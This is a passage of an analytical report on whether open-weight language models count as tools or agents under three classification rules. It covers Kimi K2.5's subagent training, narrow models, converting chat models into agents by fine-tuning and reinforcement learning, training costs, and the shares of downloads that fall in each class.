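In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. DeepSeek R1, a tool under all three rules, had been 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. A tool could still be among the strongest open models then, but the strongest one now almost certainly had environment RL.

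### How Kimi K2.5 learned to use subagents

Most agent training teaches a model to take one step after another. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains how Moonshot AI also trained K2.5 to divide a task and delegate the parts. The model in charge, called the orchestrator, can create subagents. Each subagent works on its part in its own agent loop and returns its results to the orchestrator.

If a user wanted the opening hours of 30 museums, a single agent would look them up one at a time, and its record of the task would grow with every page it read. An orchestrator could create three subagents, give each ten museums, and build a table from their reports.

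Only the orchestrator learns during this training. Moonshot AI uses versions saved partway through training as the subagents and keeps their weights frozen. If the finished table is wrong, one subagent may have made a mistake while the other two worked perfectly, and a reward based on the table would be lower for all three. With the subagents frozen, their reports are just input to the orchestrator, like the output of a search engine. Moonshot AI started with small subagents to save computation and moved to larger ones later.

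The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. With that reward alone, the orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. But the orchestrator can earn r_parallel by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot AI gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only r_perf by the end of training.

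Moonshot AI also limits how long a run can take, but it counts "critical steps" instead of all steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (mainₜ + maxᵢ subₜ,ᵢ)

Here mainₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and subₜ,ᵢ is the number subagent i takes in that stage. Only the slowest subagent counts, since the others work at the same time. If the three museum subagents need 10, 12 and 20 steps, and the orchestrator uses one step to create them and one to write the table, the run has 44 steps in total but only 22 critical steps. Splitting the same work evenly, at 14 steps each, would reduce the critical steps to 16. Adding a fourth subagent would reduce them only if the slowest subagent then needed fewer steps.

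The training tasks, such as searches across many independent sources, were too large for one agent to finish comfortably within the limits. The prompts never included instructions to use subagents.

On BrowseComp, the web search test, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with subagents. A single agent that cleared out its old context reached 74.9%, so most of that gain was possible without subagents. On WideSearch, which requires collecting large sets of facts, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and made the work up to 4.5 times faster.

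This training fits marker C as defined, because the orchestrator acts, reads the results and is rewarded for the outcome. But Kimi K2 and K2.5 both meet C, although only K2.5 is known to have been trained to delegate. The difference could matter for supervision, because a person who checks an agent by reading its trajectory would have several to read at once when the agent delegates.

### Document readers and search models

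The AIAIAI.FYI news page *Open source* lists several narrow models from late 2026. IBM's Granite Docling V2 converts documents and comes in two sizes. The smaller has 500 million parameters and processes about 18 pages a second on one graphics chip. Mistral AI's Clipstral, with 1.24 billion parameters, searches images, video clips and text. DeepSeek OCR turns pictures of pages into text.

Clipstral is a tool because of its output. It is an embedding model, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that similar things get similar lists. A search program can then compare a query u with an item v, typically by calculating

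u · v / (|u| |v|)

and show the items with the highest values. Clipstral produces no text, so it can't write a tool call at all. It is also very close to Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool.

Document readers produce text, so a maker could train one to write tool calls. Granite Docling V2 and DeepSeek OCR count as tools on the assumption that their makers didn't do this, since a page converter would have little use for tool calls. The same goes for translation models such as Google's TranslateGemma.

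A narrow purpose alone doesn't make a release a tool. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard only classifies text against a written policy, but it was made by further training gpt-oss. If a derivative keeps its parent's marks, as DeepSeek's distilled 70B model did, this classifier is agentic under the broad rule and almost certainly under the middle rule. That label reflects what the weights may still be able to do, but it describes the product poorly.

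A document reader is still a tool when an agent calls it. If an agent that pays invoices sends each scan to Granite Docling, the reader turns the page into text and the agent decides what to do with it. But a model isn't a tool just because an agent calls it, since K2.5's orchestrator calls its subagents in much the same way and they run loops of their own. Using a tool also doesn't make the whole system safe, because if the reader misreads €1,000 as €10,000, the agent may pay the larger sum.

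General models are also taking over some narrow jobs. Chat services often use a separate small model to decide whether a question needs a web search or to title a conversation. DeepSeek trained V4 to do these jobs itself when the service adds a special marker to the text, so the service doesn't have to process the conversation twice.

Ai2's Olmicro, a set of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, could be an exception to the general move towards agents. It is unclear whether the models were trained to use tools, but Ai2 published the training code, logs and intermediate versions, so outsiders can investigate.

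### Models that only write function calls

Google's FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, does one narrow job, calling functions. When a user says "wake me at seven", it can write a call that sets an alarm, and the phone's software carries it out. Its call format and training satisfy markers A and B, so it is agentic under the broad rule. DeepSeek R1, which is about 2,500 times as large, is a tool under the same rule. Under the middle rule, FunctionGemma is a tool if its training examples contain only single calls, as its job suggests. Under the strict rule, it is a tool unless Google also rewarded it for whole runs.

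The broad rule has some merit here, because nearly everything FunctionGemma writes is an action, and the software may carry it out without anyone checking. Chan and colleagues call this directness of impact. But the user has already said what to do, so there is hardly anything to plan. Training on tool calls also doesn't necessarily prepare a small model for longer work. Watt-Tool-8B, which is about 30 times as large as FunctionGemma and was also trained for tool calls, failed nearly all the agent tasks in ACEBench.

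Aguirre would probably count FunctionGemma as "Tool AI", since he allows narrow agents that people can control. A regulator could adopt the broad rule and exempt narrow models in the same way, but would then have to decide what counts as narrow. FunctionGemma produces only one kind of output, but a developer can connect that output to an alarm clock or a bank account.

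## Can a tool-like model be turned into an agent after release?

Aguirre's test of autonomy covers systems that "can easily be made to" act on their own, so it includes a tool-like model if people can easily turn it into an agent after downloading it. They can put an agent loop around the weights without changing them, or train the weights further on agent tasks. Loops alone did little to make the chat models of 2023 work as agents. Further training has worked many times since, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training, but many of the resulting models are good at only one kind of task.

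### A loop around unchanged weights

Llama 2-Chat could follow a description of a tool it had never seen, but it failed most of the tasks in AgentBench. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the 70B version on similar tasks, and it did about as badly. When a function call returned an error in one run, the model refused to fix the call and told the user to implement the function.

A better loop helps a model that already succeeds occasionally. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 100 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 5.3% of them in a loop called Terminus-2 and 13.7% in the best loop they tried. A loop can also make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presents a coding agent that fixed 42.2% of the issues with one attempt each and 59% when it chose among several attempts.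 At least one of 16 attempts was correct for 71% of the issues, so better selection could have raised the score by up to 12 percentage points.

### Teaching Llama 2 with 1,866 runs

Zeng and colleagues also trained Llama 2-Chat on records of agent work. They gathered about 35,000 tasks of six kinds, had GPT-4 attempt many of them (with GPT-3.5 doing some of the web tasks), and kept almost only the runs that were completely correct. That left 1,866 runs with an average of five turns. They mixed these with ordinary ChatGPT conversations and trained the model to maximise

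η · E_agent[log π(y | x)] + (1 − η) · E_chat[log π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability of a response y given the text x before it, and E is an average over each set of examples. They tried values of η in steps of 0.1 on the smallest model and settled on 0.2, which puts most of the weight on ordinary chat. The table shows results for the 70B model, which they called AgentLM-70B after training.

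| Task | In the training data? | Llama 2-Chat 70B | AgentLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | yes | 6.0 | 86.0 |
| Online shopping | yes | 1.5 | 64.9 |
| Linux terminal | yes | 9.0 | 21.5 |
| Simple browser tasks | no | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| Science experiments | no | 7.9 | 20.8 |
| Realistic websites | no | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The household result beat GPT-4's 78%, and even the 7B version reached 84%. But those tasks were of a kind that the models had practised. Zeng and colleagues also trained versions on only one of the two kinds of data. Their overall score for the six kinds of task that were not in training, scaled so that an average model gets 1, gives a less flattering picture:

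| Training | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2-Chat) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Chat only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Agent runs only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, the chat data accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training on agent runs alone made them much worse at new tasks. Only the 70B model clearly benefited from the agent runs on new tasks, and only when the chat data was included.

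### Coding and web agents since 2024

Most later projects narrowed their aim to one kind of work. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained web agents with reinforcement learning on a curriculum of tasks that evolved during training. Their starting models included Llama 3.1. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 tasks from real Python projects, each with a written request, tests and a working environment. Training on these tasks raised the share of issues fixed by up to 19 percentage points. Their best result on SWE-bench Verified was 32.0%, with help from a verifier, a second model that scores finished attempts to pick the best one. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) lists their 32B model, which started from Qwen2.5-Coder, at 20.6%.

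Real bug reports with usable tests take effort to find, so *SWE-smith* (2025) scaled up synthetic tasks. To make such a task, researchers generally take a working project, choose or create a change that makes some tests fail, and generate a description of the problem. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B trained on runs from SWE-smith, fixed 40.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 10.0% for its starting model.

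In July 2025, Together AI and the Agentica project built the agent DeepSWE-Preview by training Qwen3-32B with only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 tasks and without recorded runs. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model's page on Hugging Face, reports a gain of about 20 points after 200 training steps. Raoof and colleagues measured the starting model at 29.1%, which would make the gain 13 points.

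*WebGym* (2026) shows how close reinforcement learning can come to imitation. The method, applied to the image-reading model Qwen3-VL-8B, maximises

Σ over runs of 1[success] · Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where 1[success] is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other, and aₜ is the action taken in state sₜ. In other words, the model learns to repeat its own successful runs. Zeng and colleagues had trained Llama 2 to repeat GPT-4's successful runs. WebGym still satisfies marker C, because the outcomes of the model's own runs determine what it learns. Its score on unseen WebGym tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

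Raoof and colleagues returned to the broader aim of AgentTuning, with far more data. They compared 95 sources of tasks by training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs from each, and also tested ways of mixing and filtering the data. The final set had 100,000 runs based on two collections of software issues and two sets of questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.ai, produced the runs. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B on them to make OpenThinkerAgent-32B, whose average score on seven agent tests was nearly double that of Qwen3-32B.

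One of their findings supports the middle rule's emphasis on multi-step examples. They built two training sets of about 145 million tokens each, one from runs with at least five turns and the other from runs picked at random. The model trained on the longer runs fixed 24.7% of the issues, compared with 19.3% for the other model, and solved 10.9% of terminal tasks, compared with 7.1%.

### The cost of conversion

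For the same model, the number of training tokens is a rough measure of the computing used. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. The 1,866 agent runs had at most 4,096 tokens each, so one pass through them used under 8 million tokens, or less than one for every 250,000 in the original training. Adding the chat data made the total several times larger, but it was still tiny compared with the original training.

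OpenThinkerAgent-32B needed more training. Raoof and colleagues went through 100,000 runs five times, with at most 32,768 tokens in each run, for a total of at most 16.4 billion tokens. Qwen3's base training used about 36 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. Raoof and colleagues report a training time of about five hours on 96 Nvidia chips, or 480 chip-hours. They also report 30 hours on the same number of chips for the much smaller 8B model, so one of these times may be wrong. Even 30 hours would be under 3,000 chip-hours.

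Finding the recipe took far more computing than using it. At 160 chip-hours per trial, comparing the 95 task sources would have taken about 15,000 chip-hours. These figures exclude the work of producing the runs. Raoof and colleagues published their data, so the next person can skip both the comparison and the production of runs.

Reinforcement learning can also now be done with modest compute. Their main run on an 8B model took about 46 hours on 24 older A100 chips, or about 1,100 chip-hours. The Qwen team's reinforcement learning experiment with an 8B model, on mathematics and code, used 17,920 chip-hours, though the tasks and possibly the chips were different.

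Imitation also requires a teacher that can already do the tasks. In 2023 that teacher was GPT-4, and OpenAI could have cut off access to it. The maker of GLM-4.7, a later teacher, can't do that because the weights are downloadable. A stronger closed model might not have been a more useful teacher. Of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared, GPT-5.3-Codex was the best agent but produced the worst student, which solved 3.7% of terminal tasks, compared with 8.6% for GLM-4.7's student.

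### Weak starting models and failed runs

Reinforcement learning can fail if the model almost never succeeds at the task. When Raoof and colleagues applied it directly to Qwen3-8B, the share of issues fixed fell from 5.3% to 1.0%, although the score on an easier set of terminal tasks rose from 1.3% to 7.8%. A version of the same model that had first had supervised training on agent runs started at 23.7%, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 35.7%.

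The training method explains much of the difference. Like GRPO, it compares several attempts at the same task, here eight, so the model learns nothing from a task if all eight fail. If all tasks are equally hard, a model that succeeds with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)⁸ chance of at least one success, which is 35% when p is 5.3% and 89% when p is 23.7%. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a similar problem for web agents. Small general models often lack the knowledge to navigate websites, so the developers first trained theirs on a few runs by a stronger open model.

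Training can also go wrong later. In the training run that produced the best 8B model, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.13, as the model wrote longer and longer reasoning and around 80% of its attempts timed out. Raoof and colleagues kept a version saved before the collapse. It averaged 27.9% over the seven tests, hardly better than the 27.4% of an 8B model trained only to imitate 100,000 runs.

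Bad data can leave a model worse than it started. The operating-system tasks from AgentTuning came last among the 95 sources, and a Qwen3-8B trained on 10,000 new runs of those tasks fixed none of the 100 issues. The data that had helped Llama 2 in 2023 did not help on the harder tests of 2026. The ranking of good sources also varies between studies. Raoof and colleagues ranked SWE-smith first and SWE-Gym eighth, while *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* found SWE-smith slightly worse than SWE-Gym.

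### Narrow gains

Raoof and colleagues tested other groups' models on the same seven benchmarks, using the better of two loops for each. Five of the benchmarks appear here, with the average of all seven:

| Percentage | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 10.0 | 40.7 | 29.1 | 42.2 | 54.0 |
| Terminal tasks | 7.1 | 13.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 26.2 |
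| Function calls | 60.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 77.2 | 85.9 |
| Medical records | 37.4 | 32.9 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 47.8 |
| Financial filings | 14.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| Average of seven tests | 21.4 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 44.8 |

SWE-agent-LM-32B gained 31 points on bug repair but lost nearly 20 on function calls, so its average barely changed. DeepSWE-Preview also gained mostly on bug repair, and did slightly worse on terminal tasks. Someone who saw only their SWE-bench Verified scores would wrongly think both had become general agents.

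OpenThinkerAgent-32B improved on every test in the table, including three that Raoof and colleagues had not used while designing the data. This suggests that a tool-like model can be turned into an agent for a broad range of tasks. Adding more task sources didn't always help, though, as going from 8 to 16 lowered the scores on all three tests they used for development.

Outsiders also now have more material for broad training. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) released 73,883 synthetic tools, several times the number Moonshot AI describes for Kimi K2, and 79,925 tasks that use them. A language model simulates each tool. It responded correctly to 94% of 161 test calls to tools with known behaviour. Training Qwen3 models on runs with these tools improved their scores on several tests, including some with real software.

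### The gap to the developers' own agents

OpenThinkerAgent-32B averaged 44.8%, well below its teacher, GLM-4.7, at 55.7% and Kimi K2.5 at 63.2%. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-27B is smaller than OpenThinkerAgent-32B and averaged 57.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, with less than a third as many parameters as OpenThinkerAgent-32B, came within about two points of it. Starting from a newer model would probably have helped more than more work on the data.

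Outsiders can train a released model to outperform the developer's own on a single task. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba's own coding model of the same size, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, scored 51.6%. Raoof and colleagues measured what appears to be the same starting model at only 6.7%. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the final score is still high.

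### Agency in weights and agency in systems

These experiments bear on an old objection to sorting weights into tools and agents. If agency belongs to the whole system, as Bent's criteria imply, a file of weights can't be an agent by itself, and sorting files is a mistake. The opposing view is that agent training leaves lasting abilities in the weights, which then appear in whatever loop somebody runs the model in.

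Tests that change only the loop or only the weights can separate their effects, and for Qwen3-8B the weights mattered more. Switching from Terminus-2 to the best available loop added about 8 points on the 100 software issues. Keeping Terminus-2 and training the weights, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, added about 30.

The training also changed how the model worked. Raoof and colleagues compared its runs before and after reinforcement learning, using the same loop and the same issues. After training, it made 41 tool calls per run, up from 31, and corrected itself almost twice as often. It solved 18 issues it had previously failed and failed only one it had previously solved. Another 8B model, trained the same way on freelance-style jobs, instead made fewer calls and had shorter runs. Since the loop was the same throughout, these changes in behavior must come from the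 weights.

Defenders of the systems view can reply by citing Zeng and colleagues, who think that Llama 2 already had agent abilities and that their training merely activated them. Before that training, many of the model's failures were elementary, such as repeating itself or choosing an action that didn't exist. Far fewer of these remained afterward. If 1,866 examples are enough to bring out an ability, a "tool" label based on past training is a poor guide to what the weights could do after another month of work.

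That answer fits the household tasks better than the realistic websites, where the trained model still succeeded less than 4% of the time. On balance, sorting weights helps describe how a model will probably behave if someone puts it in a loop today, but it is a poor guide to how the model will behave after further training. A law that treated "tool" as a permanent property of a file would depend on that second prediction.

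### Why people would convert a tool

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will keep pushing tools towards agency. The economic half of the argument is about the person in the loop. If that person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose the programmer with the failing test spends four minutes copying text for every minute that the chat model spends writing. Even an instant model would then make the work only 1.25 times faster, while an agent loop removes the copying. People also want the result more than the advice: a driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it.

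The other half of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think and what to try next. It can also choose not to act, in which case it does the same as a tool. Gwern concludes that an agent can always match or beat a tool, provided the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act.

Actual agents don't always meet that condition. Kimi K2 and the smaller gpt-oss model can do worse at some tasks when they have tools. The costs above also suggest that most of a model's ability still came from predicting fixed text, and that agent training contributed only a small part. That part is growing, however, as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

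The economic half of the argument holds up better, and developers have moved towards agents since 2025, as it would predict. But someone who wants an agent doesn't have to convert an old tool. They can download Qwen3.5-9B for free, and it will do nearly as well as the best conversion of a model over three times its size. People have most reason to convert a tool when they have a special task, private data or an old model they already depend on. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Where one wrong action would be very expensive, it may be worth paying a person to check.

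### Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies

Earlier sections let a derivative keep its parent's marks. A fuller version of that rule takes, for each marker, the highest value among all the parents and the new training, where "yes" is higher than "unknown" and "unknown" is higher than "no". This gives the following results:

| Derivative | Parent: middle, strict | New training | Derivative: middle, strict |
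|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-70B | tool, tool | imitation of agent runs | agentic, tool |
| Qwen3-8B trained on 100,000 runs | unsettled, tool | imitation of agent runs | agentic, tool |
| Qwen3-8B with examples, then reinforcement learning | unsettled, tool | imitation and environment RL | agentic, agentic |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | agentic, agentic | imitation of agent runs | agentic, agentic |
| DeepSWE-Preview | agentic, agentic | environment RL | agentic, agentic |

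Only AgentLM-70B began as a tool under every rule. Qwen3-32B had already been through environment RL at Alibaba, so Together AI and Raoof and colleagues were improving an existing agent when they trained it further. The strict rule also classifies two models differently because they started from different models, even though they learned from 100,000 runs of the same kind.

No derivative can become a tool again under this rule, even if further training wipes out its agent skills. This is a real drawback, because training can damage an ability as basic as writing function calls, as it did in SWE-agent-LM-32B. Without the rule, though, an uploader could get an agent reclassified as a tool by training it on poetry for a few hours, and nobody could tell from the marks how much of its agent skill remained.

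A merge combines the weights of several models with the same structure, in the simplest case as an average

θ = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights. If either parent had environment RL, the merge gets a "yes" on marker C. Unlike a distilled model, it contains the trained weights themselves. The rule becomes silly when α is close to 0 or 1 and one parent contributes almost nothing, so a regulator would need a minimum share. A merge of DeepSeek R1 and V3-0324 would be agentic under the broad rule and unsettled under the other two, like V3-0324.

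Compressed copies count as the same release as the original and keep its class, but they may be worse agents because small losses add up over a long run. If compression cut the success rate of single calls from 99% to 98%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would fall from 61% to 36%. If someone compressing a model also removes parts of it and retrains the rest, the result is a fine-tune.

Applying any of this requires knowing a model's parents, the models it was made from. On Hugging Face's Hub, uploaders can name them in the model card's `base_model` field and label the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small file of changes to apply to the parent), a merge or a quantized (compressed) copy. The field names whatever model the uploader started from, which is often a chat model rather than a base model. Uploaders can also leave the field out or fill it in incorrectly.

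The tag also doesn't show what a model learned in the new training. DeepSWE-Preview and a version of Qwen3-32B tuned to write poems could have identical tags. The evidence for marker C is in the text of the card, where Agentica describes training with only reinforcement learning on software engineering. If an uploader writes no such description, readers can tell from the tag which marks a derivative inherited, but not whether it has gained any new ones.

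## How much of the downloaded stock changes class with the rule?

The table lists the classes from the earlier sections in order of release, from Llama 2 to gpt-oss. A "presumed tool" is a release classed as a tool on the assumption that its maker's brief description of the training is complete.

| Release | Date | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | tool | tool | tool |
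| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Sept. and Dec. 2023 | presumed tool | presumed tool | tool |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Dec. 2023 | presumed tool | presumed tool | presumed tool |
| Llama 3 Instruct | April 2024 | tool | tool | tool |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | April 2024 | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | May 2024 | agentic | unsettled, leans tool | unsettled |
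| Llama 3.1 Instruct | July 2024 | agentic | agentic | tool |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | agentic | probably agentic | unsettled |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Sept. 2024 | agentic | unsettled, leans tool | tool |
| DeepSeek V3 | Dec. 2024 | probably agentic | unsettled | tool |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan. 2025 | tool | tool | tool |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | March 2025 | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| Qwen3-32B, 235B-A22B | April 2025 | agentic | agentic | agentic |
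| Qwen3-0.6B to 14B, 30B-A3B | April 2025 | agentic | unsettled, leans agentic | tool |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | July 2025 | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B 2507 | July 2025 | agentic | probably agentic | probably agentic |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | July 2025 | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | agentic | agentic | probably tool |
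| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug. 2025 | agentic | probably agentic | probably agentic |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | Aug. 2025 | agentic | almost certainly agentic | probably agentic |

Eleven of the 21 rows keep, or probably keep, the same class under all three rules. In the other ten, the class changes with the rule or depends on something the maker never disclosed. But some of these models have far more downloads than others, so a count of rows is a poor measure of the downloaded stock.

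### Seven to nine billion parameters

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. Most of their data comes from Hugging Face. Their appendix lists the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size groups, as of 23 May 2026. The group from 7 to 9 billion parameters took 33.8% of all the downloads they tracked, more than any other. Its ten leading models had 649.5 million between them:

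| Release | Downloads (millions) | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 | agentic | agentic | tool |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 | agentic | unsettled, leans tool | tool |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 64.6 | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | agentic | unsettled, leans agentic | tool |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 58.7 | presumed tool | presumed tool | presumed tool |
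| Llama 3 8B (base) | 42.3 | tool | tool | tool |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 42.0 | tool | tool | tool |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.3 | agentic | unsettled, leans tool | unsettled |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 31.2 | tool | tool | tool |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |

The two base models count as tools under every rule because the chat models built on them do. A derivative keeps its parent's marks, so a base model can't be more agentic than its chat version.

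Four models are agentic under the broad rule:

152.4 + 133.8 + 63.0 + 31.3 = 380.5 million, or 59% of the group.

The two Qwen vision models could raise that to 475.3 million, or 73%, but the documents cited here don't establish how Alibaba trained either of them.

Under the middle rule, only Llama 3.1 8B is certain, with 23% of the downloads. Adding Qwen3-8B, which leans agentic, gives

152.4 + 63.0 = 215.4 million, or 33%.

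Qwen2.5-7B could change the agentic share more than any other model, because it accounts for a fifth of the group's downloads and Alibaba never said whether the model's training examples included multi-step tool use. If they did, the agentic share would be 54%.

The strict share is zero, because no maker has reported training any of these ten models with environment RL. Classing the distilled Qwen3-8B with its teachers would raise the share to 10%, or 63.0 million downloads.

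### Above 250 billion parameters

The largest models have far fewer downloads, with 119.2 million for the top ten. Lambert and Brand group models by total parameters, not by the number active for each token, so this group includes all the full-size DeepSeek models.

| Release | Downloads (millions) | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 | tool | tool | tool |
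| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 20.6 | probably tool | probably tool | tool |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.5 | probably agentic | unsettled | tool |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.0 | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7 | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.8 | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| GLM-5 (8-bit copy) | 7.9 | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 5.2 | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
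| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 3.9 | agentic | agentic | tool |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 | leans agentic | leans agentic | leans agentic |

Qwen3.5 leans agentic because Alibaba titled its announcement "Towards native multimodal agents", which counts as a "yes" on marker D. The documents cited here don't establish how Alibaba trained the model.

With the probable and leaning cases included, everything except R1 and the Llama base model is agentic under the broad rule:

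119.2 − 24.8 − 20.6 = 73.8 million, or 62%.

The middle rule leaves five models:

16.0 + 11.7 + 7.9 + 3.9 + 3.8 = 43.3 million, or 36%.

The strict rule removes only Llama 3.1 405B Instruct from those five, which leaves 39.4 million, or 33%.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how sorting by family can distort the result. People downloaded its base version about five times as often as its chat version. If both versions took the chat version's class, the broad share would rise from 62% to 79%.

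The next table shows how much the totals depend on unsettled cases. The last column counts every unsettled release as agentic but leaves out presumed and probable tools.

| Agentic share of downloads | Settled cases only | With probable and leaning cases | With all unsettled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 billion, broad | 59% | 59% | 73% |
| 7 to 9 billion, middle | 23% | 33% | 73% |
| 7 to 9 billion, strict | 0% | 0% | 19% |
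| Above 250 billion, broad | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| Above 250 billion, middle | 33% | 36% | 62% |
| Above 250 billion, strict | 30% | 33% | 45% |

The choice between the middle and strict rules hardly affects how the largest models are classified, but it determines whether the smaller group contains any agents.

### A late surge and a question about distillation

DeepSeek V3.2 supplies 16.0 of the 39.4 million strict downloads, and its count looks odd beside another of Lambert and Brand's measures. They divide a model's downloads t days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size group at the same age:

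RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(t)

Kimi K2.5 scored 9.55 on this measure at 90 days. It had 11.7 million downloads by late May, so C₁₀ at 90 days was at most 11.7 million / 9.55, or about 1.2 million. V3.2 stayed below the tenth-place line throughout the monitored period, so it had fewer than 1.2 million downloads in March 2026. It gained nearly 15 million more by 23 May.

Many new users could explain that, and so could a few automated systems repeatedly fetching the same files. If V3.2 had stayed at 1.2 million downloads, the strict share above 250 billion parameters would be 24%.

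Across all seven size groups, the distillation question affects the total more than V3.2 does. The strict total, which counts only listed releases whose makers clearly reported environment RL on the released weights, is 74.1 million downloads. It covers Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The lists also include five of the small Qwen3 models distilled from larger ones, which have 273.8 million downloads, 108 million of them for Qwen3-0.6B. Putting distilled models in their teachers' class would make the strict total almost five times as large.

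The strict class of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small vision model, is also uncertain, and it affects the result nearly as much. The model has 206.8 million downloads, the most of any on the lists, and its strict class is more doubtful than those of the larger Qwen3-VL models. In the group from 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b has 48% of the top ten's downloads, and its strict class is marked only "probably".

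### What a download count misses

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the servers that hold a model's files, including requests by scripts. A company that tests its software every night may therefore download the same model each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests downloaded OPT-125M, an old 125-million-parameter model that few people still used.

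Longpre and colleagues had more detailed records, so they counted at most one download per user per day. They also counted downloads only during a model's first year, before automatic traffic could outnumber the rest. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek R1 came first, with 2.8% of downloads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in September 2024, did not make their top ten, but it has more than five times R1's downloads in Lambert and Brand's lists.

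The two counts cover different periods, so they needn't agree. But repeated requests probably inflate the figures for small models much more than those for R1, which few people can run. Comparing the two size groups by raw downloads therefore exaggerates how much more widespread the small models are. Pooling the groups would give too much weight to Qwen2.5, which is agentic under the broad rule, and too little to R1, which is a tool under every rule.

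The count leaves out other copies. A company can download a model once and run it on a thousand machines, and cloud services keep their own copies for customers. Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads, while Hugging Face counted 2,045 million in 2026 up to the summer, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. ModelScope might account for some of the difference, though Alibaba's figure covers only six months.

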